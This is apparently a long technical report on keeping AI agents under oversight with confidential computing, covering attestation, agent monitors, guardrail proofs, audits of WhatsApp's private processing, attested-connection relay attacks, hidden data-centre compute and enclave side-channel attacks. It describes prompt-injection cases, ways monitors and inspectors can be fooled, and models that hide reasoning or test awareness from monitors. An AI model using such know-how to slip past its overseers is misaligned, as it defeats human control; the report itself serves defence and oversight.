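Nothing in the table can keep the service running, because signatures and encryption can't force a machine to run. The provider's hypervisor still decides when the virtual machine gets processor time, and the provider's network carries every message. According to Forough and colleagues, an operator can refuse to start a confidential virtual machine, starve it of processor or GPU time, delay the attestation service, or shut down the whole system. A machine that is off can't sign a report of the shutdown.

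The company can still decide beforehand how to respond to missing evidence, and a sensible rule is to give it the same consequences as bad evidence. Ten-minute payment tokens already work this way, since a monitor that can't report can't renew its token.

The evening log needs something similar. If the provider destroys the virtual machine at 17:50, that day's log never arrives. The monitor could send the office a short signed message every minute with the number of log entries so far and a hash of the latest one. If the last message arrives at 17:49 and gives 396 entries, the company knows how much of the record it has lost up to that minute, but not what happened afterwards.

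In a stricter arrangement, the monitor sends each payment's log entry to the office and waits for a receipt before paying. The provider then could not suppress the record without also stopping the payment. However, every payment would need a network round trip, and the monitor could make no payments while the connection was down.

Most silences will have ordinary causes, such as maintenance or a cut cable, and an overseer who stops work every time will come under pressure to relax the rule. The payment service's statement helps because it shows whether money moved during the silence, and the provider can't edit it.

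The rule also suits paying invoices better than work that can't be interrupted. A late payment is a nuisance, but a cold store needs its cooling to keep running. If an agent ran the cooling, the company would need a person or a simpler controller to take over when the messages stopped, and that replacement would become part of the trusted computing base.

### The path from the monitor to the tools

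All of this assumes that payments go through the monitor. An attestation report can show that the monitor is running unaltered even if the agent has found another way to pay. To bypass the monitor, the agent would need a credential and a network route, so the company has to control both.

Copies of credentials tend to spread. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys (the passwords that programs use with online services) and that only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities. If the agent shares a payment key with the accounts department, locking one copy inside the monitor achieves little, because the agent may find another in a script or an old email. The payment service's statement also becomes a weaker check, because it can't show who used the key.

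The company therefore needs a key reserved for this monitor, which the key server releases only after attestation. In *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, Lahiri (2026) similarly argues that Microsoft's customers should verify systems, software and AI assets before releasing data, credentials or models to them. Even a well-kept credential has limits. Some systems issue short-lived certificates to running programs after checking their properties. Otsuka and colleagues observe that such a certificate proves a trusted process is at the other end of the connection but does not guarantee what that process will do next.

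Network rules are just as easy to get wrong, as the misconfigured test environment behind the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July shows.

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe a design called Omega that tries to close off both routes. Its core is the Trusted Agent Platform, which runs many agents inside a single AMD confidential virtual machine. AMD's hardware can divide such a machine into privilege levels, and Omega uses three of them:

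- Level 0 has a small program that runs the virtual TPM and controls which level can access which memory. Its designers call it the "trusted monitor", although it doesn't check what agents do.
- Level 1 has the platform itself, which handles the network, storage and GPU, and an orchestrator, which starts agents and checks their actions.
- Level 2 has the agents and the language model.

Each agent has its own memory and no direct access to the network. To use a tool, it sends a message to the orchestrator, which extracts the destination, function and arguments and compares them with the policy. The orchestrator then forwards the message or returns an error. On such a platform, the company could allow no more than forty calls, all to the payment service's payment function and each for an amount below the limit. If an agent wrote a script to contact the payment service directly, the script would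 fail because it would have no network access either.

Omega applies these rules to messages that go to tools and other agents, but not to an agent's requests to its language model. Bodea and colleagues reason that a bad plan does harm only when the agent acts on it.

The researchers tested the rules against five kinds of attack in which malicious text reaches the agent. In one, a user asks for a guitar, and the attacker has planted text saying that guitars always come in pairs. The rules cut the share of attempts that led to a harmful tool call from about 98% to zero. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers wrote each policy knowing the attack it had to stop, and the tools were mock-ups. In another kind of attack, planted text raises the amount of a money transfer, and the defence is to ask the user for confirmation. This works only if the user notices the wrong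 amount, so the user is also part of the trusted computing base.

The rules also didn't fully restore the agent's accuracy. With the best of the three models tested, the agent made the correct tool call for 99% of ordinary requests. That fell to 71% when the malicious text was present and recovered only to 81% with the policy on. The improvement came from the error messages, which let the model try again.

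### The monitor's own judgement

Omega's policy engine applies fixed rules, so whether a payment goes out doesn't depend on a model's judgement. A fixed rule can check a bank account against a list of approved suppliers, but it can't detect that an invoice for 900 office chairs makes no sense for a firm of thirty people. To catch problems like this, the company has to give the monitor a language model, whose judgement then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

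Large AI developers already rely on several models at once. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, in order: probes that read activations (the numbers inside a neural network as it computes), a reviewer model, an investigating agent, and a further automated investigation. Human response follows. Each layer is another chance to catch a bad action, provided the layers don't all fail for the same reason.

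In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents developers deploy internally. A monitor from the same model family as the agent may share its blind spots. If both read the same input, such as an invoice, the monitor may also fall for an instruction hidden in it. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside developers' organizations and test specific claims about the monitors, including that they cover every internal deployment and would detect a rogue deployment.

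It is not yet clear how well these monitors work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops. Monitoring an agent's written reasoning looks especially vulnerable to this. Anthropic's interpretability team reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

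Developers can also monitor a model's activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built from two copies of the model under study. One copy is trained to turn an activation into a text description, and the other is trained to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't explicitly reward faithful or even readable descriptions.

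The descriptions still grew more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they pointed to cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. The researchers corroborated such findings with other methods. A monitor that has to approve a payment within a second or two would rarely have time for such checks.

Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained versions of their tool for popular open models, so the company could try one if the model on its rented server is among them. If the company sends its prompts to an outside provider, it can't read the activations and would have to trust the provider to read them.

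The company can limit how much depends on the model by running the fixed rules first and allowing the model only to refuse a payment or refer it to a person. A fooled model then can't let through anything the rules forbid. If the model can grant exceptions, however, the payment limit holds only when the model judges correctly.

### Two published trust boundaries

Forough and colleagues divide an agent into five layers: perception (taking in messages and documents), planning, memory, action through tools, and coordination with other agents. Their model of a single protected agent puts the parts of these layers that hold secrets or make decisions into one enclave. Omega has a similar outer boundary and further divisions inside it.

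| | Single-agent model of Forough and colleagues | Omega, from Bodea and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the boundary | The agent and its language model, local memory, credentials, and checks on tool use and document retrieval | The AMD and NVIDIA hardware, the level 0 program, the platform and the orchestrator; also agents and models, which count as untrusted until Omega has measured them |
| Outside or only partly covered | Document databases, external storage, tools and other services | The provider's host software and management systems, storage, external services |
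| Not defended against | Effects of malicious text on the model, denial of service, invasive physical attacks | Physical, side-channel and denial-of-service attacks |
| Reported cost | 4–8% of GPU throughput, in tests of Intel TDX with NVIDIA's H100 | Each step of a task takes 7% longer than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers |

The divisions inside the boundary matter to an overseer. In the single-agent model, the checks on tool use share an enclave with the agent, so nothing protects the checks from the agent. Omega's privilege levels would separate them, but the prototype that Bodea and colleagues evaluated had neither that isolation nor the measured start-up.

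The barrier would add an estimated 0.03% at most to the time for a task, since a round trip between levels takes about 0.01 milliseconds. This is good evidence that the barrier would slow tasks very little, but the tests can't show whether it would hold.

Omega's trusted base includes much more code than the small program at level 0. The prototype's platform uses Linux, the orchestrator is a Python program, and the policy checks run on a separate open-source engine. A serious bug in any of them could defeat the checks. Omega also has to trust the registry outside the virtual machine that supplies its agents, models and baseline policies. After Omega validates a component, such as a tool server, it assumes the component will keep behaving as measured and does not defend against a later compromise.

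The 7% and 36% figures come from web tasks with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the gap arises because the ordinary virtual machines and containers used a GPU with its protection off. Omega was 5–20% faster per step than giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine, mainly because those machines take about 18 seconds to start. This comparison excludes Omega's measurement time. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, although Omega can reuse most of these results. Attesting the input and output of each request added about 0.2 seconds. A policy check took 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a model call. A company using agents to pay invoices would hardly notice these delays.

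The 4–8% loss of GPU throughput shrinks when the GPU handles more requests at once. Forough and colleagues caution that benchmarks have mostly covered models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, so the loss is less certain for models above 400 billion or for many agents sharing a GPU.

They also rate seven systems against their nine security goals. Omega has the widest coverage, protecting five goals directly and the other four partially. Some of the credit looks generous. They give Omega a partial mark for side-channel resistance, although its designers exclude side-channel attacks. They also write that Omega's tests showed how easily an attacker can impersonate a tool server without attestation, but Bodea and colleagues did not test impersonation because they consider the design itself to prevent it.

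None of the seven systems gets a full mark for freshness. Omega comes close for its own storage by attaching a number from a trusted counter to each log entry, so it must also rely on that counter. The company could instead store the latest number on its office computer, but then the monitor would have to contact the office whenever it needs to check that its stored log is current.

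## What does a valid attestation show about an agent, and what does it leave open?

To conclude that its agent is under control, the company needs more than a valid attestation. It also needs evidence about what happened after start-up, both on this machine and on any other machine that could do the same work.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) is about people who use an agent that somebody else built. Developers often advertise a guardrail, a check that screens an agent's messages or tool calls. Someone who uses the agent through a chat service can't tell whether the developer switched the guardrail on. The developer could publish the whole agent for inspection, but its instructions are often a trade secret.

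The researchers therefore split the software in two. The public part is a wrapper program that contains an open-source guardrail and its settings. It starts first, inside an enclave, and the platform measures it. The wrapper then loads the private part, the developer's agent, which the platform does not measure. Everything the agent receives or sends, including its tool calls, passes through the wrapper.

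For each answer, the enclave produces a signed document containing two hashes. One is the measurement of the wrapper. The other ties the document to the conversation:

commitment = Hash(question, answer)

The user computes the expected measurement from the published source code, recomputes the commitment, and checks the signature. If everything matches, the published wrapper produced this answer to this question. The check reveals nothing to the user about the agent's private instructions. The conversation isn't secret from the developer, who usually relays it.

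Jin and colleagues built the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's cloud version of the technology. Amazon's hypervisor measures the code, and Amazon's certificates back the signature. The proof protects users from a developer who lies about the guardrail, but users still have to trust Amazon.

Guardrail checks and answers took 25–38% longer inside an enclave than outside. In one test, the average answer took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing the signed document added about a tenth of a second, and the user's check of it took five milliseconds. The server running the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary server that could run the agent, mainly because a Nitro enclave has to hold its whole operating system and software in memory. That is about $140 a month instead of $8, which matters to a hobbyist but hardly to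 a business.

The researchers also simulated tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100, and the answer shown to the user in another 100. Verification caught every case. This confirms that the software makes the comparisons correctly, but hashes and signatures almost guarantee that result, and none of the tests tried to bypass the wrapper.

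The guardrail itself did much worse in one set of tests, which used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Its F1 score on unsafe content was 0.56, where 1 would mean that it caught everything unsafe and raised no false alarms. It caught 54% of the unsafe items, and 41% of the items it flagged were harmless. The unsafe items it missed would each still come with a valid proof that the guardrail had checked them. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

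Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can deliberately look for such errors by testing a private copy until misleading answers pass. The researchers give the example of a financial news agent that shows valid proofs alongside false advice. The agent is also unmeasured code inside the enclave, so it may be able to bypass the wrapper if it can run commands there. To prevent this, the researchers propose letting developers load only text prompts, which rules out agents that bring their own code.

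A valid attestation doesn't fully prove even that the guardrail ran. In the experiments, the wrapper called Llama Guard over the internet on an outside service, so the measurement covered the code that made the call but not the model that answered it. Jin and colleagues leave each user to decide whether to trust such services.

### Attesting what the agent does

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, propose collecting evidence about the agent's behaviour instead. Their system, AEGIS, is for supercomputing clusters, where many researchers' jobs share disks and processors. They worry about an agent that has valid credentials but follows instructions an attacker has planted in its data. File permissions don't stop it, because it has all of its user's permissions. The cluster also has to allow the agent's encrypted connection to its language model, and the agent can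 send stolen data out through that connection.

AEGIS gives each agent a profile based on its task. The profile lists the files the agent may read, the addresses it may contact, the amount of data it may send, the tools it may run, and whether it may exchange data with other agents. A person can write the profile, or a language model can draft it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job number so an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.

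On each machine, a small program in the kernel then records the agent's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, contact an address or start a program. Once a second, a collector sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, the cluster slows the job down, cuts it off from shared files, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

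The researchers tried four kinds of attack:

- They hid instructions in a shared data file.
- They left instructions in a temporary folder used by all jobs on the same machine.
- They compromised a tool so that its output contained instructions.
- They had one agent leave data where a second agent could pick it up and send it out.

AEGIS detected all four attacks in each of three trials, typically after half a second. That delay is mostly due to the one-second reporting interval, since the attacks began halfway through it. With a ten-second interval, detection took five seconds.

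In a separate set of simulated runs, AEGIS detected three of four attacks without its optional list of known malicious phrases, and all four with it. Removing any one of three other checks, such as the limit on data volume, also let exactly one attack through, and a profile that listed only permitted file paths caught none. Each check evidently helps detect attacks, but four attacks that the designers chose are weak evidence about attacks they didn't think of. AEGIS raised no false alarms on six harmless workflows, though these contained only 42 actions.

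AEGIS reacts after the agent has acted. In the live tests, the agent had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected it. That is far too little for a genome but enough for a payment key. An agent could also send any data to a permitted address if it stayed under the volume limit. Li and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile, and recommend that people review profiles when the stakes are high.

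Li and colleagues' design also assumes that the kernel, the collector and the scheduler are sound, that the verifier's signing keys are safe, and that nobody has compromised the cluster's administrators. The company can't assume much of this. A university cluster's administrators are on the overseer's side, but the rented server's administrators work for the provider, which could send the verifier a clean record of an agent that was misbehaving. The company could run the kernel and collector inside its confidential virtual machine and attest them there, but the agent would then be running on the same kernel that reports on it.

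### Changes after launch

Even a fresh report repeats the digest from launch, so it can't reveal unauthorised code loaded later or an intruder's changes to the kernel. Spina and colleagues complain that most current practice still treats the launch check as if it held for the machine's whole lifetime.

This is a particular problem with agents because they change their surroundings as part of their work. After launch, an agent may write and run scripts, install software, and keep notes that shape its later decisions. The invoices that might redirect the company's agent also arrive after launch.

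Spina and colleagues drafted a framework with three layers of evidence, covering the hardware and firmware, the software image, and the running state. Under it, the machine checks the running state every 60 seconds by default. For the kernel, it hashes the tables that route programs' requests and compares the loaded modules with an approved list. For applications, it compares new processes and outgoing connections with an expected pattern. Unusual behaviour by an application may raise only an alert, but a failure in any layer means withdrawing trust.

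In the sixty seconds between two checks, an agent could make about 35 tool calls at the speed of the model calls in the Omega tests. Periodic checks may catch a compromised machine before the evening log arrives, but the monitor still has to block a forbidden payment itself.

A thorough kernel check can require reading gigabytes of memory, which is too much to send to an outside verifier every minute. Spina and colleagues therefore put the component that evaluates the evidence inside the enclave or next to it, and send out only a signed result. This also keeps the machine's contents private. However, the company would then depend on an evaluator that runs on the machine being checked. On AMD processors, the evaluator could run at the same protected privilege level as a virtual TPM.

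These checks would also miss some changes. Spina and colleagues note that an intruder with enough privilege can redirect kernel functions without altering any of the tables. Data can leave inside permitted connections, for instance encoded in the website names a machine looks up. An attacker who stays within the expected pattern sets off no alarm, and that pattern probably has to be loose for a general-purpose agent.

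Gloria Z adds that a program can be present in an image without ever running. A digest that includes the company's monitor doesn't by itself show that the monitor started. Tinfoil, which runs AI models in enclaves, deals with this by measuring a small boot program that runs first. The boot program enforces a configuration file whose hash is in the measured start-up options. It then collects the GPU's attestation and adds the outcome to the signed report. A measured boot program could likewise start the company's monitor and refuse to start the agent if the monitor failed.

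### Settings that nobody measured

A launch digest can also miss things that affect the machine from the start. An audit of WhatsApp gives the best public example. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them, but Meta wanted to offer AI summaries, which need larger models than a phone can run. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that sends the messages to confidential virtual machines with AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The phone checks the attestation and looks up the measurements in a log run by Cloudflare, an outside firm. This check is meant to stop Meta from running a version that nobody else can discover.

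The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the system before launch. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), records twelve weeks of work and 28 issues, eight of them high severity. A separate audit by NCC Group listed another 21, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes four of the problems in detail.

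Two of the flaws involved data that the measurement left out. In one, the virtual machine read a file of environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start, after the hardware had taken the measurement. Some of these variables can make a program load extra code. A malicious insider at Meta could have used one to copy out every message, and the phone would still have received a valid attestation. Meta now restricts what the variables can contain and rejects dangerous variables.

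The other unmeasured data was a set of tables that describe the attached hardware to an operating system. In a virtual machine, these tables come from the hypervisor. A malicious hypervisor could have listed a fake device, and the virtual machine would have given that device access to protected memory. Meta wrote its own bootloader to verify the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

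The remaining two problems were in how the phone checked the evidence. It relied on the firmware version stated in the report, but compromised old firmware could report a newer version. The phone now takes the version from AMD's certificate for the signing key, which the firmware can't forge. The reports also contained no random value from the phone, so an attacker who broke into an enclave once could have saved its report and keys and used them on a fake server indefinitely. Meta now includes a random value from the phone's connection in each report.

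Trail of Bits advises developers to measure everything an enclave loads and to treat anything unmeasured as potentially hostile. For the company, this includes the monitor's policy file. If the file is stored unmeasured on the provider's disk, the provider can raise the payment limit, and the monitor will still attest correctly while enforcing the new limit. The company could sign the file and build the matching public key into the measured image. As with the log, the provider could still substitute an older signed copy unless the monitor checked the version number with the office.

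Gloria Z describes a similar problem with model weights. If a hashing scheme doesn't record how the numbers fit together, two models that behave quite differently can have the same hash without anyone breaking the hash function.

Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly resolved four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and explained why. Trail of Bits attributes the problems to implementation and deployment, not to the idea of an enclave, and expects other projects to repeat them. It thinks testing with malicious inputs and misbehaving components would have caught many of them. Outsiders still can't fully reproduce the virtual machine's image from its source, which limits how well they can check what a measurement stands for. If a company with Meta's resources had eight serious findings, a small firm that writes its own monitor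 should probably expect some too.

### Connections that end at the wrong machine

Even a correctly measured enclave can't protect the company's secrets if they go to another machine. Most attested connections use TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. A TLS server normally presents a certificate for its long-term identity, which the client checks. Intel's RA-TLS and TLS-a, an IETF draft, replace that certificate with attestation evidence.

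*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that clients using these designs verify only that some enclave is running the right software, not which server they have reached. An attacker can divert a client's connection to any other enclave in the world that runs the same software. This may do little harm if all of those enclaves are sound, but an attacker who has compromised one of them can divert every client to it.

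The company's check of the chip's identifier guards against this if the provider reveals it. Meta took a similar step after the audit by publishing the identities of its authorised hosts in outside logs. Even a known chip could be in an unexpected place, since proving its location requires separate evidence.

Later work found a different weakness, the relay attack, in which the attacker's machine answers the client but passes on genuine evidence from an honest enclave. The client approves the honest enclave and then sends its data to the attacker. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, assume the attacker has learned the short-lived private key that the enclave's software created for the connection. The key might leak, or poor random numbers might make it predictable. The attacker doesn't need physical access to the server.

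The researchers tested seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. Using ProVerif, a program that analyses mathematical models of protocols, they found that none of the seven tied the evidence to the keys that encrypt the application's data. According to an August 2026 version of the same draft, the three methods that included a value exported from the session during the handshake did tie the evidence to the connection's first shared secret. The researchers' own improved method also tied it to the keys that protect the handshake, but not to the keys that encrypt the application's data.

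One of the failed methods combines a random number from the client with the server's public key, as the company's procedure does. The company also encrypts the payment credential to that key, so an attacker who relays the report can read the credential only if they have also obtained the private key.

After the Trail of Bits audit, Meta's repair used a random number from the phone's connection, which was another of the failed methods. The September version of the draft lists an updated Meta design under the combined method and describes it as still vulnerable. Meta revised its white paper again in October. In the abstract of a talk also titled *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar points out that the Trail of Bits review hadn't found the relay attacks. But the auditors had recommended tying evidence to the connection more strongly, and gave the IETF draft that Sardar proposes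 as the repair as an example.

Other developers have responded in different ways since the researchers first reported the weakness to a vendor in October 2025. The weakness received a public identifier and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 in March 2026. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its vulnerable software, and the vulnerable IETF draft was withdrawn. Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake in September. Edgeless Systems published advisories about its product Contrast, but Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues think it remains vulnerable.

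They also use severity scores to argue that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. This comparison isn't very convincing, because two of the attacks on their list have no score. The formal result is much stronger evidence, within the assumptions of the model, and the researchers report that other IETF participants have reproduced it.

*Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), the repair under discussion, starts with an ordinary TLS handshake. The client then asks for attestation over the encrypted connection. The server's reply depends on key material from that session (slides by Usama and Tiru, 2026), so evidence from another session should fail the check. The client can also ask again later, which an overseer needs for repeated checks.

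Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues believe that this approach can tie evidence to the keys that encrypt application data, but the formal analysis was still under way when Sardar wrote the talk abstract. When attestation follows the handshake, an encrypted connection exists before the client knows whether the server is acceptable. According to minutes from the IETF's *SEAT* working group in November 2025, Paul Wouters asked how to prevent an application from using the connection too early. The company's key server already waits for the evidence to pass, but every other program that sends data to the enclave would have to do the same.

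The group had not settled on a design by the following spring. Minutes from the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* in March 2026 show that 19 of the 26 people who answered a poll had not read the latest version of a competing proposal to perform attestation during the handshake.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues write that evidence about an AI agent's technical state "should not be equated with governability". An agent can run on the right software and use a properly attested connection, and still have more authority than its task needs. In their view, someone also has to be answerable for what the agent does and able to intervene.

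### Undeclared machines

A valid attestation from one confidential virtual machine also doesn't show what else is running on the same hardware, which Gloria Z calls "the gaping hole in this plan". A hypervisor can run one virtual machine that produces valid attestations and a second that uses a different model or has no monitor. The two are isolated from each other, so the first can't report on the second. A data centre could produce valid attestations that seem to account for every GPU while using some of its capacity for other work.

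A chat agent that uses proof-of-guardrail can have the same problem. Its developer could use an unguarded copy to answer some users and produce proofs only for those who ask. Each proof covers one answer, so a user who checks one answer learns nothing about the others.

The problem is most serious for an inspectorate that monitors an agreement to limit AI development. Gloria Z says an inspectorate would have to verify that an operator's declarations of its workloads are accurate, that the declared workloads follow the rules, and that no workloads are missing. Attestation helps with the first two. For the third, the inspectorate needs an upper bound on undeclared computing power, whether from unregistered chips or spare time on known ones.

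Gloria Z gives a rough estimate of how small that limit has to be. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and hides 1% of its capacity. The hidden part equals 100 GPUs, which together perform 10¹⁷ operations a second. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, has proposed a treaty with a "strict threshold" of 10²⁴ operations. Reaching it takes:

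10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds

There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so this is about 116 days, which Gloria Z rounds to 100. The same calculation for other shares shows how precise the accounting would have to be:

| Hidden share | Equivalent GPUs | Operations per second | Time to reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 10¹⁹ | 28 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 10¹⁷ | 116 days |
| 0.32% | 32 | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | About a year |
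| 0.1% | 10 | 10¹⁶ | 3.2 years |

To be confident that a site of this size couldn't cross the threshold within a year, an inspectorate would have to account for about 99.7% of the site's capacity. This estimate assumes that the hidden GPUs run at full speed without interruption. At 40% of that speed, the 1% case would take about 290 days, and the inspectorate could tolerate a somewhat larger gap. But an operator with several sites could hide a smaller share at each and combine the results.

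Gloria Z lists several ways to narrow the gap. On-chip counters could record how much work the chip does, although detailed counters can leak secrets from enclaves. Meters could track a site's electricity use and network traffic, which differ between training a model and running one. Undeclared work that made up 1% of the total would be hard to detect this way if the declared work varied by more than that from day to day.

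Inspectors could also issue surprise challenges. They might give a GPU a quick calculation that it can finish in time only if the declared model is already in its memory, or rerun randomly chosen past workloads to see whether they needed as much computing as the operator declared. A cheating operator would have to keep its false account consistent across all these checks. Gloria Z notes that researchers have tested promising techniques with a small model in a processor's enclave but still need to try them with frontier models and in production.

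The company has an easier task than the inspectorate because its key server won't release the payment key to unmonitored copies of the virtual machine, however many the provider starts. A GPU needs no such key to train a model. Gloria Z mentions a possible substitute, a limit built into the chip on how many operations it is licensed to perform. An operator who reached the limit would need a new licence, which the inspectorate could refuse until the accounts added up.

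## Can the software that controls a server break its enclaves?

The company's checks all assume that the provider's hypervisor can't get past the processor's isolation. Researchers have repeatedly got past it on Intel and AMD processors, using only software that a server's operator controls. On an open network or in a rival state's data centre, the operator may be the attacker. At a large cloud provider, the more likely attackers are rogue employees or skilled intruders, according to SecurityWeek's *New ‘StackWarp’ Attack Threatens Confidential VMs on AMD Processors*.

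Some of these breaks leak data from the enclave, which may show the provider what the monitor looks for. Others let the provider change what happens inside the enclave, including the monitor's verdict on a payment. The most serious ones let the provider produce false attestation reports, which can hide a leak or an altered monitor from the company.

### Why isolated programs leak

The host can't read an enclave's memory directly, but it runs on the same processor and manages much of it. Suppose the company's monitor runs extra checks on payments above $10,000, and the code for those checks occupies its own part of memory. If the provider can tell when the monitor uses that part, it can work out the threshold after watching enough payments. It then knows that an invoice for $9,999 would avoid the checks.

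Shared caches can reveal how an enclave uses memory. A cache is a small, fast memory inside the processor that holds recently used data. When one program loads data into it, this may push out another program's data, and the other program then runs slightly slower. Software outside the enclave can use these delays to infer roughly which parts of memory the enclave used.

Page faults reveal memory use in less detail but with less noise. The hypervisor still decides which memory a virtual machine gets, in 4-kilobyte pages, and the processor notifies it when the virtual machine needs a page that isn't available. The hypervisor can therefore learn which pages a program uses and in what order. It also controls the timers that interrupt programs. *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (Wilke, 2025) describes how attackers have used timers to pause an enclave after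 each instruction, which gives them a much more detailed trace.

Speculative execution saves time by letting the processor start on instructions before it has confirmed that the program needs them or has permission to run them. If either check fails, the processor discards the results. But the discarded work may already have changed what is in the cache, and that change can remain, so a secret can leave a trace there even though no program ever officially received it.

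A processor's power use depends slightly on the data it handles, so software that can read the power meter may learn something about that data. Software that can lower the voltage can make the processor miscalculate, and a wrong result may expose a key or change a program's decision.

Programmers can prevent many of these leaks by writing code that runs the same instructions and uses the same memory addresses regardless of the data. Wilke considers this feasible, though error-prone, for small applications and cryptographic libraries, but not for all the software in a confidential virtual machine. The company could write its payment-limit check this way but couldn't rewrite Linux.

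### Foreshadow and Plundervolt

Foreshadow, published in August 2018, used speculative execution to read the contents of Intel SGX enclaves from other software on the same machine. The attack also extracted the machine's attestation key from Intel's own Quoting Enclave, so the researchers could sign valid reports for software that had never run in an enclave. Intel released microcode that clears the affected cache when an enclave stops running, replaced the attestation keys, and fixed the flaw in the hardware of later processors.

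Plundervolt followed in December 2019 and needed administrator rights on the host. Intel allowed software to adjust the processor's voltage, and the researchers used this control to cause errors in calculations inside enclaves. They recovered cryptographic keys from the faulty results. Memory encryption didn't prevent this, because the errors happened inside the processor. Intel's update let computer makers disable the voltage control, and a remote party can tell from the attestation whether it is disabled.

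### What the host can still see

Intel designed TDX after years of attacks on SGX, but a host can still observe which small blocks of memory a TDX virtual machine uses. *TDXRay* (2026) describes a tool that runs on the host and records this memory use by combining four newly identified side channels. The tool requires no change to the virtual machine.

In one test, the researchers recovered an encryption key from a program that used a version of the AES cipher that looks up values in tables. Cryptographers have known for many years that this version leaks, so a careful developer would have chosen another.

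The second test is harder to dismiss because it recovered users' prompts to a language model from a single recording. The leak came from tokenization, which splits text into short pieces and looks up a number for each in a table. Different pieces use different parts of the table, so the pattern of memory use depends on the text.

If the company's monitor consults a model inside the enclave, the monitor's prompts contain the rules for what to flag. A provider that recovers the prompts learns these rules but can't change them. A payment limit, for example, still works when everyone knows it. The company loses more from a leak if its monitor depends on surprise, for example by testing the agent with fake invoices. A leak can also compromise integrity if it exposes the payment credential or the key that signs the log.

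*TDXRay* discusses a short-term defence called oblivious RAM, which disguises memory accesses so that their pattern no longer depends on the data. For the longer term, it recommends improving TDX and similar designs.

AMD's processors also leak data. *SKYFALL*, by a team at ETH Zurich and Google, shows how a hypervisor can read data that a SEV-SNP virtual machine has left in the processor's cache. The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine, though they made this easier by having the virtual machine pause while the key was in use (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026). They also relied on gaps in AMD's fixes for a related group of flaws from July 2025.

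### Interfering with a running program

StackWarp, published in January 2026, let a malicious hypervisor change the stack pointer inside a SEV-SNP virtual machine. A program uses the stack pointer to find its current working data and where to return after a subroutine. If the pointer is wrong, the program can read the wrong data or continue in the wrong place.

In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) recovered a private key, logged in remotely without the password, and gained full administrator rights in two different ways. An intruder with those rights on the company's virtual machine could rewrite the monitor, and the next attestation report would still contain the correct launch digest.

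The flaw depends on simultaneous multithreading, in which two programs run on one processor core at the same time. Customers can set a SEV-SNP launch policy that forbids it, though this reduces speed somewhat. The policy appears in the attestation report.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* gives StackWarp a severity score of 3.2 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 4.6 on a newer version. AMD had released a microcode fix on 14 July 2025, six months before publication. The scores are a poor guide to the company's risk. They include no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers recovered a private key, and they are low partly because an attacker needs administrator rights on the host, which the provider already has.

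In 2024, a team at ETH Zurich used malicious interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and handle an event, to interfere with running virtual machines. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* reported that the attack, called Heckler, targeted both SEV-SNP and TDX. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a host setting that could make AMD's Secure Processor copy outdated data, so that a virtual machine loses its latest changes. On the company's server, this could undo the monitor's latest update to its daily spending total.

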